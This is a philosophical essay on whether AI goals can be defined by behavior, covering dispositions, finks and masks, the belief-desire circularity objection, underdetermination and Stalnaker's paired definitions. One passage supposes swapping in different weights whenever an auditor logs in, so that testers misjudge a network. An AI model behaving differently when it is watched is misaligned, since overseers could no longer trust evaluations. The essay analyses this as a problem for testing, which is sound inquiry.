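# Can an AI system's goals be defined by its behavior? The circularity and holism objections

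## Wanting as a disposition to act

People explain what others do by citing what they want. For example, she crossed the road because she wanted to catch the bus. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed over what such a want is. The behavioral-dispositional analysis, which became prominent in the middle of the twentieth century, holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. It makes no appeal to feelings or anything else private. The best-known objection is that the analysis is circular, since what people do out of a desire depends on what they believe. The analysis matters again today because engineers and philosophers attribute goals to AI systems, often with little evidence beyond what the systems do.

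"Want" and "desire" are interchangeable in this debate. People often use "goal" for the same kind of state in a trained network, and using the word does not imply that the network is conscious.

### Dispositions, finks and masks

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it, and it is fragile even if it never breaks. Dispositions are slightly odd properties because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, two objects can differ in their dispositions merely through what they might do. Words like "fragile" also don't specify the trigger or the response exactly, such as whether a twist is enough or whether splintering counts. So philosophers usually work with an explicit form, the disposition to do A when C, where C is the stimulus and A the response.

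What does it take to have a disposition of that form? Rudolf Carnap tried to introduce such words with the plain "if" of formal logic: if someone puts x into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That rule leaves it open whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble. The natural repair is to talk about what would happen:

> x is disposed to do A when C if and only if x would do A if C were the case.

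This is the simple conditional analysis, which was widely accepted for a time. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls it "Simple indeed – but false."

The counterexamples that persuaded Lewis came from C. B. Martin. In one, a device attached to a dead electrical wire senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live at that moment. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis counts it as live even though it is dead. In the other, the device works in reverse on a live wire. The wire is live but would not conduct if a conductor touched it, because the device would cut the current first. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when it vanishes as soon as something tests it. Lewis observes that a real device, the fast circuit breaker, comes close to the reversed case, because electrocution takes a little time and the breaker cuts it off partway.

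A mask instead blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but the packing keeps it from breaking when struck. Here too the disposition is present, but the conditional "if the glass were struck, it would break" is false.

Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, defend the simple analysis and reject the verdicts. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. Lewis designed a case to block this kind of reply. A sorcerer takes a liking to a glass and resolves that, if anything ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to make it tough. He does nothing else. His glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line. Those are fragile, so his is fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.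 The argument assumes that intrinsically identical things subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, which a determined defender of the simple analysis can deny. Lewis concedes that this assumption conflicts with the simple analysis, but he finds the simple analysis less compelling. Schlosser reports in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that philosophers now widely reject the conditional analysis, mainly because of finks and masks.

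Lewis's own repair adds what he calls a causal basis. When a struck glass breaks, some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, joins with the blow to cause the breaking, and that property is the causal basis of its fragility. On the reformed analysis, x is disposed to do A when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to do A. The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, because the condition concerns what would happen if it kept its structure. The packed glass is still a problem, since it would keep its structure and not break. Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more specifically ("struck without packing"), much as Choi and Gundersen do, and the *Dispositions* entry notes that this fits poorly with his own premise about duplicates.

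Some wants also seem to be finkish or masked. A swimmer may want all afternoon to jump from the high board, then lose the want when she stands at the edge. A prisoner may want to walk out but stay because the door is locked. Defining wanting by what a person *would* do gets both cases wrong. It is safer to define it by what a person is *disposed* to do, and to leave the analysis of dispositions to a separate theory.

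### The formula and its appeal

Put that way, the analysis is short:

> S wants that P if and only if S is disposed to act in ways that tend to bring it about that P.

Someone who wants the kitchen warm is disposed to shut the window, turn up the heating, or ask whoever came in last to close the door. On the dispositional analysis, wanting the kitchen warm is nothing more than having such dispositions. The best-known modern version is Robert Stalnaker's (1984), which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes and applies to AI systems. On Stalnaker's version, to want P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. The condition about beliefs is needed because someone who turns the wrong dial, believing it controls the heating, still wants the kitchen warm. The circularity objection targets this condition because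 it explains wanting partly in terms of belief.

The classic case for this approach is Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed a view he traced to Descartes, that a person's mental life is a series of inner episodes only that person can witness. If wanting were such an episode, nobody could check whether anyone else wanted anything. Yet teachers, magistrates and friends settle such questions every day, and correct themselves when they go wrong, so Ryle concluded that the view must be mistaken. To ascribe a motive, he argued, is to describe what a person "tends to try to do or bring about"; "want" and "desire" do not name pangs or itches. Other people can discover these tendencies by watching, asking, and seeing what happens when circumstances change. The account also covers wants that nobody is currently feeling. A sleeping student still wants her degree, much as a glass in the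 cupboard is still fragile.

Ryle thought that a single want can show itself in many kinds of act. Some dispositions are simple, such as a pipe smoker's habit, which shows itself in filling, lighting and drawing on a pipe. Others, such as hardness, have no standard expression: a hard object resists deformation, gives out a sharp sound when struck, and hurts the person who walks into it. Ryle remarks that Jane Austen had to describe her heroine's actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a thousand different situations to show the particular kind of pride the heroine has. Wants also have no standard expression, so the "ways" in the formula stand for an open-ended list.

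A dispositional account of wanting can do without hidden inner objects and still allow that the inside of a thing matters. Peter Geach objected in 1957 that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who said that a magnetized bar differs from an unmagnetized one only in what it would do, since physicists look for the difference in the iron. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, replies that Ryle was concerned with what dispositional statements mean, and that explaining why a thing has its dispositions is a job for science. This seems right as a defence of the analysis. Its defenders can accept that every want has a causal basis in the brain. They deny only that we have to know that basis to know what someone wants.

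### Was Ryle a behaviorist?

Behaviorism in psychology began as a proposal about method. In his 1913 manifesto, John B. Watson urged psychologists to study behavior and give up introspection. Philosophical behaviorism is a doctrine about what mental words mean and what mental states are. Its logical (or analytical) form, which textbooks associate with Carl Hempel, Carnap and Ryle, is the view that statements about a person's mind can be translated into statements about behavior and dispositions to behave.

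Philosophers disagree about whether Ryle held this view. He predicted that readers would "harmlessly" stigmatize his book as behaviorist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* lists him as a behaviorist, but notes that philosophers like him tended to play down the label. Place thinks the label fits. He reads Ryle as holding that everyday talk about minds serves mainly to describe and explain what other people publicly say and do, and that a hypothetical statement can give the meaning of a dispositional one. Ryle accepted that there are some private events, such as pains and tunes running through the head, but Place regards these as a small minority.

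The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects this account, arguing that Ryle never tried to translate statements about the mind into statements about behavior. He treated "Jones believes the earth is round" as something like a season ticket, which entitles its holder to infer an indefinite range of things about Jones, including imaginings that need not show in his behavior.

Ryle's text partly supports both sides. He writes about brittleness as if the hypothetical fully captured it. But he says that unpacking "gregarious" would take an infinite series of hypotheticals, and nobody can write out an infinite translation. Wanting is surely closer to gregariousness than to brittleness, so the Stanford entry has the better case about wanting. If it does, an objection to *defining* desire by behavior may apply to the logical behaviorists but not to Ryle.

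### Reading goals off a policy

In AI, the counterpart of a person's dispositions to act is a policy, the complete rule that gives a network's output, or the probabilities of its possible outputs, for every input history. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation so far, and for a program that plays a game, it is everything that has appeared on the screen. A policy is in effect a very long list of dispositions in the explicit form, each with a condition C, an action A and often a probability.

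Nobody can inspect the whole list, but anyone with access to the system can sample it. The tester presents an input, records the output, and repeats this to estimate how often each output occurs. She then changes one detail and runs the trials again. This is hardly possible with people, because they remember earlier trials. A network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can start afresh each time. The weights, together with the program that runs them, are the causal basis of the network's dispositions. Copying them produces exact duplicates, which Lewis had to imagine with his production line. If his premise about duplicates holds, a test on one copy reveals the dispositions of the others.

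AI systems can also have finks and masks. A filter that blocks certain answers before they reach the user is a mask, like packing material around a glass. A company that loaded different weights whenever an auditor logged in would be acting as a fink, like the sorcerer who changes a glass when it is struck. In both cases, a tester who records only the outputs will misjudge the original network.

Suppose a network steers a character through mazes. The character reaches the exit in every maze in the sample, and when the tester blocks one corridor, it takes another. The tester says that the network's goal is to reach the exit. She first generalizes from the sample to the network's policy, which is ordinary induction and can be mistaken. She then infers a goal from the policy, and the philosophical analysis is supposed to justify this second inference.

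Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to language agents, more elaborate systems in which a language model runs inside a program that stores observations and plans as text. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, was initially described as having the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, and so, on Stalnaker's theory, as grounds for attributing a desire. They think the internal state that best qualifies as the desire is a sentence in the agent's memory stating that it has that desire. In Lewis's terms, that sentence looks like part of a causal basis for the disposition. The maze network need not contain such a sentence, but they think a theory like Stalnaker's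 can attribute desires to simple systems too, since it requires no particular internal structure.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) more cautiously describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions "as if" they had beliefs and goals, which leaves open whether they have any.

### Definition, constitution, evidence

Someone who says that a network's goals are "a matter of its dispositions" could mean any of three things.

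- **Definition:** "has the goal that P" *means* "is disposed to act in ways that tend to bring it about that P".
- **Constitution:** having the goal *consists in* having those dispositions, whatever the words mean.
- **Evidence:** the dispositions are *good grounds* for attributing the goal, whatever the goal consists in.

Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, separates the claim about meaning from the claim about what mental states are, and observes that behaviorists expected the first to establish the second. If "want" could be defined in terms of dispositions to act, a want would be nothing more than those dispositions. But the constitution claim does not need the definition. Lightning is a motion of electric charges, to use Place's example from 1954, and people understood the word "lightning" for centuries without suspecting this. Wanting might also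 turn out to consist in dispositions, even if no analysis of the word "want" would ever have revealed it. The evidence claim, that behavior is evidence of wants, is weaker still, since a fever is evidence of an infection but the infection does not consist in the fever.

Critics therefore have to say whether they are attacking the claim about definition, constitution or evidence. Circularity is a fault in a definition. A dictionary that explained "buy" only by "sell", and "sell" only by "buy", would be useless to a newcomer, but that would not show that sales consist in anything beyond what buyers and sellers do. To refute the constitution claim, a critic needs a different argument, such as a case of two agents with all the same dispositions but different wants. The evidence claim fails only if an agent's dispositions give no reason to attribute one goal rather than another. This evidence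 may well be ambiguous because action also depends on belief, but that is a separate objection and needs its own argument. The tester can still predict that the character will head for the exit in the next maze without having decided what a goal is.

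## The objection: what a desire leads to depends on belief

A man who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella if he thinks it is going to rain. If he expects a fine day, he will leave it at home, though he wants to stay dry just as much. So wanting to stay dry is at most a disposition to take an umbrella when one believes that rain is coming, which defines wanting partly in terms of belief. Belief has the same problem in reverse, because expecting rain disposes a person to take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, calls the difficulty the intentional circle and traces it to two books of 1957, Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*. Neither book states the objection quite as textbooks now do. Chisholm wrote mainly about expecting and Geach about believing, and the version aimed at desire combines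 their points.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm was defending Franz Brentano's thesis that mental attitudes have objects in a way that nothing physical does. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm called a sentence like "Diogenes looked for an honest man" intentional, because neither it nor its denial implies that there are any honest men, or that there are none. He held that we need either intentional sentences or special terms to describe believing, wanting or perceiving, and that we need neither to describe the physical world. A definition of a mental word in plain physical terms would refute him, so he looked for the most promising one.

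Chisholm chose expectation as one of the simplest cases. He tried to define it by saying that a person expects an event if her body is in a state that only the event would fulfill or only its absence would disrupt. "Fulfill" might mean something like the reinforcement psychologists study in animals, and "disrupt" something like surprise or shock. He allowed that a dog waiting for food after a bell might be in such a state, and that physiologists might one day describe it.

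Chisholm then applied the definition to a man and found that it needed four other mental terms. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, nothing fulfills his state, so the definition needs a clause about whom he *takes* her to be. If he recognizes her but believes he is at the bus terminal, meeting her may surprise him, so the definition also needs a clause about where he *believes* he is. If his visit is short and he is not concerned about her, he may feel neither fulfillment nor shock. Adding "provided he *looks for* her" brings in another intentional verb, and even then he may be busy satisfying some stronger *desire*.

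In a footnote, Chisholm also criticized a definition closer to Stalnaker's. R. B. Braithwaite had suggested in 1946 that someone believes a proposition if he acts in ways that tend to satisfy his "springs of action" if the proposition is true but not if it is false. Chisholm's counterexample is a person who wishes to survive a trip over Niagara Falls and correctly believes that the water below is deep, but acts in a way that does not tend to satisfy his wish. Presumably he also has a false belief about what deep water does for people who fall into it. Stalnaker's condition that *all* the agent's beliefs be true would handle this case, but not Chisholm's other complaint, that "spring of action" is a word for wanting and itself needs a definition.

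Chisholm showed that one definition fails and that each obvious repair brings back a mental word, but he did not prove that every definition must fail. He thought someone might still define the simple expectancies of infants and animals, and perhaps build up from them. Until someone did, he claimed only "some justification" for Brentano's thesis. A behaviorist could reasonably keep looking for a definition until a critic explains why the repairs keep bringing back mental words.

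### The gardener who expects rain

Geach partly explained this with one of Ryle's own examples. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. In a passage that Place quotes, Geach replies that nobody can describe an action as "acting as if you held such-and-such a belief" without taking the agent's wants for granted. Ryle had assumed those wants, without saying so, when he used the word "gardener". A corrupt servant who hoped to ruin the garden might expect the same rain and behave quite differently.

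Geach's second case is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Geach suggests that Johnson may have begun by standing there bareheaded until the threatened shower fell. Most people who expect a shower go indoors. An onlooker could tell from Johnson's standing there that he expected rain only if she knew that he wanted to do penance.

So the repairs fail because a belief favors an action only together with something the agent wants. Place notes that Geach did not make the converse point, that a want favors an action only together with a belief, though many others have. Someone who wants her roses to flourish and thinks salt is a fertilizer will salt them, which nobody could predict from the want alone.

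### The argument in steps

With both halves in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. What a desire disposes an agent to do depends on what the agent believes.
2. What a belief disposes an agent to do depends on what the agent wants.
3. A behavioral definition of a desire or a belief has to specify the behavior that goes with it.
4. So a behavioral definition of a desire has to mention beliefs, and a behavioral definition of a belief has to mention desires.
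5. If we explain "desire" partly by "belief", and "belief" partly by "desire", we have not explained either in terms of behavior alone.
6. So nobody can define desire or belief in terms of behavior alone.

The first two premises are close to common sense, and almost nobody in this debate denies them, but they can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, an agent's beliefs interfere with his desires from outside, as packing material keeps a glass from breaking. On the strong reading, which is a form of holism, a state's connection to belief is part of what makes it a desire. Schlosser argues for the strong reading. For example, on one proposal, a person believes something if and only if she would assert it when asked, but some people do not want to say what they believe. Schlosser thinks these people reveal a link between believing and wanting that is essential to both, so they are more than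 exceptions to a rule. If he is right, nobody can answer the objection just by finding a way to set exceptions aside.

### Three different complaints

People who call the behavioral analysis circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and the replies to them differ.

The numbered argument objects that the definition is circular. A second objection, which Schlosser credits to Jaegwon Kim, is that it leads to a regress. Indefinitely many conditions, inside and outside the agent, can stop a mental state from showing in behavior, so the definition would need endless qualifications. Schlosser regards circularity as the deeper fault, because some of the qualifications will inevitably mention other mental states. Still, a definition could have either fault without the other. A list of purely physical conditions, such as a jammed door or numb legs, might go on forever without being circular.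 The dictionary's definitions of "buy" and "sell" were circular even though there were only two short entries.

The remaining objection is underdetermination, which does not depend on how, or whether, we define "desire". Everything an agent does, and everything it would do, might fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. If so, we could not tell from its behavior which of those goals it has.

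### Two doors

A small example brings out all three complaints. An agent faces two closed doors and always takes the left one. Behind one door is an apple and behind the other a battery. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the apple is on the left, that is, how strongly it believes this on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *a* and *b* be the utilities of the apple and the battery, numbers for how much the agent values each. The expected utility of a door is the average of what it might hide, weighted by credence:

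> left: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
>
> right: (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

If we subtract the second line from the first, we get the expected gain from going left:

> (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

The first bracket contains only belief and the second only desire. An agent that maximizes expected utility always goes left when their product is positive, which happens when both brackets are positive or both are negative. Suppose the agent is fairly sure that the apple is on the left and wants the apple (*p* = 0.9, *a* = 1, *b* = 0). The gain from going left is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it is instead fairly sure that the battery is on the left and wants the battery (*p* = 0.1, *a* = 0, *b* = 1), the gain is (−0.8) × (−1) = 0.8, so reversing both the belief and the desire doesn't change the choice.

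Both pairs also produce the same strength of preference for the left door. Studying a less decisive agent, one that goes left more often the more it expects to gain, would therefore not help, because both pairs predict the same frequency. Other pairs do too. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.7 that values the apple at 2 and the battery at 0 also expects to gain 0.8. If we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, we can infer from its choice only that the two brackets have the same sign.

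Wanting the apple can't be defined as being disposed to take the left door, since the agent that wants the battery has that disposition too. "Disposed to take the left door when it believes the apple is there" is better, but it mentions belief. If we then define believing that the apple is on the left as being disposed to go left when one wants the apple, each definition relies on the other. Both also face Kim's regress, because they need a proviso that the agent does not think that the left door is locked, that the apple is poisoned, that someone will punish it for going left, and so on.

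Opening the doors is a good test of what the agent wants, but it assumes that the agent recognizes what it sees. Suppose the agent sees an apple on the left and a battery on the right and still goes left. In ordinary life we would conclude that it wants the apple. A stubborn critic can say that it mistakes apples for batteries, just as Jones might mistake his aunt for a stranger, and that it still wants a battery. This reply credits the agent with a strange error, and more tests will force the critic to add more errors. Whether she can always keep going, and what errors she would have to assume, is partly a mathematical question, to be taken up with the formal results on choice.

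### Many tracks, and other things being equal

Ryle could reply to the claim that a behavioral definition has to specify the behavior, since he denied that believing or wanting has a single standard expression. His example is a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold. We can still tell that he has doubts if he stays near the bank, calls the children back when they head for the middle, and watches the life-belts. No single act defines the belief that the ice is thin, but many together can leave little doubt that he holds it.

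This is excellent advice about evidence. A critic who reverses the skater's beliefs and desires together now has to explain all of his behavior at once, including the life-belts, and most of her alternatives will seem implausible. But it is a much weaker reply to the circularity charge. We can infer from his calling the children away from the middle that he thinks the ice is thin, but only if he wants them safe. Each item on Ryle's list raises Geach's question again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ryle's account already allows for the circle, because someone who holds it can explain mental states together rather than one at a time, and need not carry the explanation down to "motions and noises". According to the encyclopedia, this means giving up the hope of reducing the mental to the physical through behavior. Ryle may never have wanted that reduction, so giving it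 up may be a small loss for him.

Owens (2014) develops a similar thought. In his view, when we say what someone believes or wants, we are describing the person's whole profile of dispositions, including dispositions to feel and to think, rather than naming separate inner states with separate causal roles. If he is right, it was a mistake to look for a definition of each desire on its own. But a defender of this approach still has to explain which profiles go with which sets of beliefs and desires, and the two-door example suggests that one profile may go with several sets.

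Another reply is to add the qualification "other things being equal". Other things being equal, wanting to stay dry disposes people to take umbrellas, much as a struck match lights. The claim about matches is useful even though nobody has listed everything that could go wrong, such as damp or wind. This seems a fair answer to the regress, since unfinished lists of this kind are used throughout the sciences. But it does not remove the circularity, because the "other things" in the umbrella case include the agent's thinking that it might rain, and the definition therefore still depends on a mental condition.

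### Super-spartans

Hilary Putnam's best-known case against behaviorism concerns pain, but it bears on the same reply. He imagined a community of super-spartans who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, and to talk about their pain in pleasant, even voices. He then imagined super-super-spartans, who have done this for so long that they will not even admit to being in pain. If such people are possible, Putnam argued, then "she is in pain" implies nothing about how she behaves, or even about how she normally or probably behaves.

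A behaviorist can say that a completely paralyzed man who wants to move is disposed to move *if able*, and can describe what disables him, such as a severed spinal cord, in physical terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the behaviorist cannot do this for the super-super-spartans, because they hold back by an effort of will, made for the sake of an ideal. Ned Block noticed that the reverse case is also a problem. Someone who is in no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain may have all the dispositions of someone who is in pain and has ordinary preferences. This case has the same structure as the two-door example, with pain in place of belief.

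Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that beliefs are dispositions but does not hold this about pain, thinks Putnam's argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that solubility is not a disposition. He imagines a planet with a single small pool of water, whose inhabitants are determined to keep it pure. Their machines wrap a membrane round anything that falls in, or knock each escaping molecule back into place, so sugar never dissolves there. The sugar is still disposed to dissolve, but the machines prevent it. In the same way, Schwitzgebel argues, the super-super-spartans' intense desire to hide their pain counteracts their disposition to show it.

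Schwitzgebel is right that Putnam's case does not show that a mental state cannot *be* a disposition, since the disposition may only be masked. But we can explain what masks sugar's solubility using only chemistry and engineering, while explaining what masks the spartans' pain requires mentioning a desire. So the reply supports the claim that mental states are dispositions, but it does not help define them by behavior. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to think and feel, which the spartans do display, though not in public. This moves even further from defining the mind by outward behavior, and the change is large enough to need separate treatment.

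### Two dispositions and one current

Place accepts that behavior depends on belief and desire together, but he denies that this refutes Ryle. He points out that some pairs of physical properties work the same way. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire depends on both the voltage between its ends and its resistance, so nobody can predict the current from only one of them. Place regards voltage and resistance as dispositional properties, and the fact that the current depends on both is no reason to deny that they are.

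A desire can be a disposition even if what it leads to depends on belief. The best short reply to anyone who infers otherwise is that salt's disposition to dissolve also depends on water's ability to dissolve it.

But the comparison also supports the objection. Current is voltage multiplied by conductance (one divided by resistance), just as the gain from going left is a belief bracket multiplied by a desire bracket. Someone who knows only the current cannot recover the two factors, because 8 volts across 10 ohms and 0.8 volts across 1 ohm both give 0.8 amperes. This isn't a problem for physicists because they can find the voltage in other ways, for example by measuring the force between charged plates while no current flows. Place's analogy doesn't show whether we have a similar way to find out about either belief or desire without first assuming the other.

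Patrick Suppes (1969), in *Behaviorism*, thinks scientists can make progress without settling such questions of definition. Newton and Descartes never defined Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion in their own terms, and this did not hold back mechanics. Suppes says that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage similarly built a theory of degrees of belief "in blithe independence of Brentano's thesis". Psychologists have used choices between bets to study belief, and Suppes cites a general finding that most people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

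Suppes shows that a science can do without definitions, and so avoid the circularity charge, but his example is open to Geach's objection. Someone who bets on outsiders at the racetrack may overestimate their chances, or she may estimate them correctly and enjoy the thrill of a long shot. To infer her beliefs from her bets, the psychologist has to assume something about what she wants. Her bets alone therefore underdetermine her beliefs and desires.

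### Is the circle a bad one?

The argument's remaining step is the claim that a circular explanation explains nothing in behavioral terms. *Two Types of Circularity* (Humberstone 1997) distinguishes two faults that people tend to confuse. An account of a concept is analytically circular if it uses that concept, either openly or through words that depend on it. It is inferentially circular if we must already know whether the concept applies to find out whether the account's conditions hold.

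Humberstone illustrates the difference with memory theories of personal identity, which say roughly that a woman today is the girl who went to a certain school if she remembers going there. People sometimes seem to remember things that happened to somebody else, so we may have to establish that she was that girl before we can tell whether her memory is genuine. This would be an inferential circle, and it would make the theory useless for deciding whether she was that girl, even if the word "identity" never appeared in it.

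If wanting is defined in terms of belief, and believing in terms of desire, the definitions are analytically circular and cannot explain mental words to a creature that has none. Whether they are also inferentially circular depends on how we find out what an agent believes. If we can do so only from its actions, and only by already knowing what it wants, then the circle is as bad as the critics say. But we often have other evidence. If we saw a woman read the timetable, we conclude that she knows when the train leaves, and only afterwards ask why she is running. That conclusion rests on assumptions about people, such as that they usually take in what they read, which could be wrong in her case, but it does not rest on assumptions about whether she wants to catch the train. So a circular account of desire may still help us find out what someone wants, provided that we have some independent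 evidence about belief, but it would not be a purely behavioral definition.

### What would follow for a network

Take a network that steers a character through the left door every time, and suppose that each charge in turn is correct.

If the definition is circular, nobody can translate "the network has the goal of reaching the apple" into a statement about its policy without using words like "believes". That would refute the claim that goals can be defined by behavior, but it would not affect the claims that behavior constitutes goals or is evidence of them.

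Kim's regress would show that no finite list of tests could *define* having the goal. The regress is less of a problem for describing networks than for describing people. A network that can read only a limited amount of text at a time has a finite, though enormous, number of possible input histories, so a complete statement of its policy exists in principle, and that statement contains no mental words. But it would describe only one network. A definition of the goal would have to cover every possible system that has it, including systems with odd beliefs about doors, so it would again need qualifications about what the system believes.

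Underdetermination is the serious problem. Suppose the apple pair and the battery pair both fit the network's entire policy, including what it does when the doors are open, and nothing else about its behavior favors either. Then its outputs give no reason to say that it wants apples rather than batteries, and the evidence claim fails as well, at least for this goal. The tester could still predict everything this network will do, because the two pairs agree on all of it, but she could not predict what would happen if an engineer changed its beliefs and left its goal alone. If the engineer raised its credence that the apple is on the left to 0.9, a network that wanted the apple would go left as before, but one that wanted the battery would now go right.

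## Defining belief and desire as a pair

One reply to the circularity objection accepts its first two premises and defines belief and desire together. Stalnaker's account of wanting is one half of such a pair. In *Inquiry* (1984) he called belief and desire "correlative" states, and his two definitions amount to this:

> S desires that P if and only if S is disposed to do what would tend to make P true, supposing all of S's beliefs were true.
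>
> S believes that P if and only if S is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy S's desires, supposing P and all of S's other beliefs were true.

Suppose a woman boards the train at platform 2. On this account, she counts as wanting to get to Leeds if, were her beliefs true, boarding would tend to take her there. One of those beliefs is that the train goes to Leeds. She counts as having that belief if, were it true, boarding would tend to satisfy her desires. Both attributions would still hold even if the train were actually going to York.

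Each definition uses the term the other defines, so they are plainly circular. But neither mentions any *particular* belief or desire. Stalnaker writes "whatever they are" in both, and this deals with many of the provisos that made Kim's regress look endless. We don't have to add "unless she thinks the train is on fire", because if she does think so, that is already among the beliefs we suppose true when we work out what boarding would lead to.

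### Acting as if something were true

Some other dispositional accounts define belief but not desire. R. B. Braithwaite, whose 1946 definition Chisholm criticized, had proposed in the early 1930s that to believe a proposition is to entertain it and to be disposed to act as if it were true. How someone acts as if it will rain depends on what Braithwaite called her springs of action. These included her intentions, wants, instinctive needs and drives, which he took to be inner causes of what she does. He did not define them in terms of belief, so his account is not circular. But Chisholm's complaint that the springs of action themselves need a definition still applies. Defining them without mental words looks feasible for thirst but hopeless for the intention to write a novel.

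Marcus (1991), in *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, complained that Braithwaite had tied belief to language. If believing always involves entertaining a proposition, animals without language have no beliefs and people have no unconscious ones. On Marcus's own account, someone believes that a state of affairs obtains if, given their desires, needs and outward circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it did, or, as Richard (2013) puts it, to behave in a way that would be appropriate if it did. A dog that trots to its bowl at the sound of a can opener may therefore believe that food is coming. A dog that has just eaten may believe the same thing and stay on the rug, so Marcus, like Braithwaite, must refer to desires to say what behavior a belief leads to.

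Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, calls belief of this kind "behavioural" and describes a version, which he credits to Stalnaker, that treats all of an agent's beliefs at once. In this version, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world where her behavior would do best at satisfying her desires. For example, a walker wants to get home quickly and dry, so she packs a raincoat and takes the valley path, which crosses a river. The raincoat is worth carrying only if it rains, and the path is worth taking only if the bridge is standing. Her behavior does best in the worlds with both rain and a bridge, so she believes that it will rain and that the bridge is standing. We can identify both beliefs without defining each one separately with the qualification "other things being equal", but only if we know what she wants.

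This version has the odd consequence that everyone believes every mathematical truth, because those truths hold in every possible world and so in all the worlds that remain for any agent. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, notes that there would then be only one mathematical truth, which we all know because we all know that 0 = 0. If a bookkeeper writes that 17 × 24 is 418, there is no possible world in which she is right. Pettit accepts that, strictly speaking, she cannot believe the false sum, only that the words or figures she accepts express a truth. Stalnaker defends the general approach, arguing that beliefs guide action by distinguishing between possible situations, and that how someone represents those situations makes no difference to what she believes. This is hard to accept about the bookkeeper, whose mistake seems to be about arithmetic.

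Pettit wanted a notion of belief that would explain how philosophers can discover something new in what people already believe. His notion of "practical" belief keeps appropriate action as the first mark of belief and adds a disposition to reason in a pattern that fits the belief. For example, someone who has never formulated the principle that promises bind may still treat "I said I would" as a reason to go. But which actions count as appropriate still depends on desire, so the added disposition doesn't remove the circularity.

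### Is the circle vicious?

Two circular descriptions can be informative together. Suppose that x is 10 minus y, and y is 10 minus x. Neither description gives you a number unless you already have the other number. Yet together they exclude some pairs. The numbers 6 and 4 fit, and so do 7 and 3, but 6 and 5 do not.

Stalnaker's definitions work in much the same way. Let B(h) be the beliefs that an interpreter attributes to a system after input history h, and let D be the desires she attributes to it. If we use Pettit's idea of doing best, the joint condition on a policy is roughly this:

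> There are some B and D such that, after every history h, the system does what would satisfy D better than any alternative if B(h) were true.

An interpreter can check this condition by testing whether any belief-goal pair fits. She does not need to know the system's beliefs before she can work out its goals, or its goals before she can work out its beliefs. In Humberstone's terms, the definitions are analytically circular, but using them need not involve inferential circularity. David Lewis's method uses Ramsey sentences to remove the mental words as well.

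Some policies fail the condition. Imagine a network that sees two pieces of fruit at a time and takes one. It takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. If it sees the fruit correctly and its desires stay the same, it must value each fruit it takes above the one it leaves. It would then value apples above apples, which is impossible, so no such pair of beliefs and desires fits its choices.

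An interpreter could keep attributing beliefs and desires to the network by giving it a new desire for every pair of fruits. If this is allowed, every policy passes, so the joint test is worth applying only if a single pair of belief and desire has to cover many situations. Even then, some very simple things pass. We could credit a thermometer with wanting its reading to match the room's temperature and believing that the room is at 20 degrees. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Daniel Dennett and others reply that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact, and we already understand thermometers perfectly well as artifacts.

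This seems a good answer to the circularity objection. The objection shows that we cannot define desires in terms of behavior first and beliefs afterwards, or the other way round, but it does not rule out a behavioral condition on having both. The joint condition does not solve the problem of underdetermination, though. The two descriptions of x and y allow any numbers that add up to 10, just as the two-door example allowed two belief-goal pairs that fit the same choices. To pick out 6 and 4, we need a further fact, such as that x is greater than y by 2.

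### Looking back to the causes of belief

In Stanley's terms, what someone is disposed to do is the forward-looking side of belief. Stalnaker adds a backward-looking side, which is what a belief indicates about the world. He proposes that a person believes that P if she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if P is true, and would be in *because* P is true or because of something that entails P. A tree's rings indicate its age in a similar way, but when conditions are not optimal, as in a severe drought, the tree may fail to add a ring.

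In Stalnaker's view, beliefs have determinate contents because of their causal connections with the world, and they count as beliefs because they combine with desires to guide action. Tree rings also carry information, but they aren't beliefs because they don't play this role.

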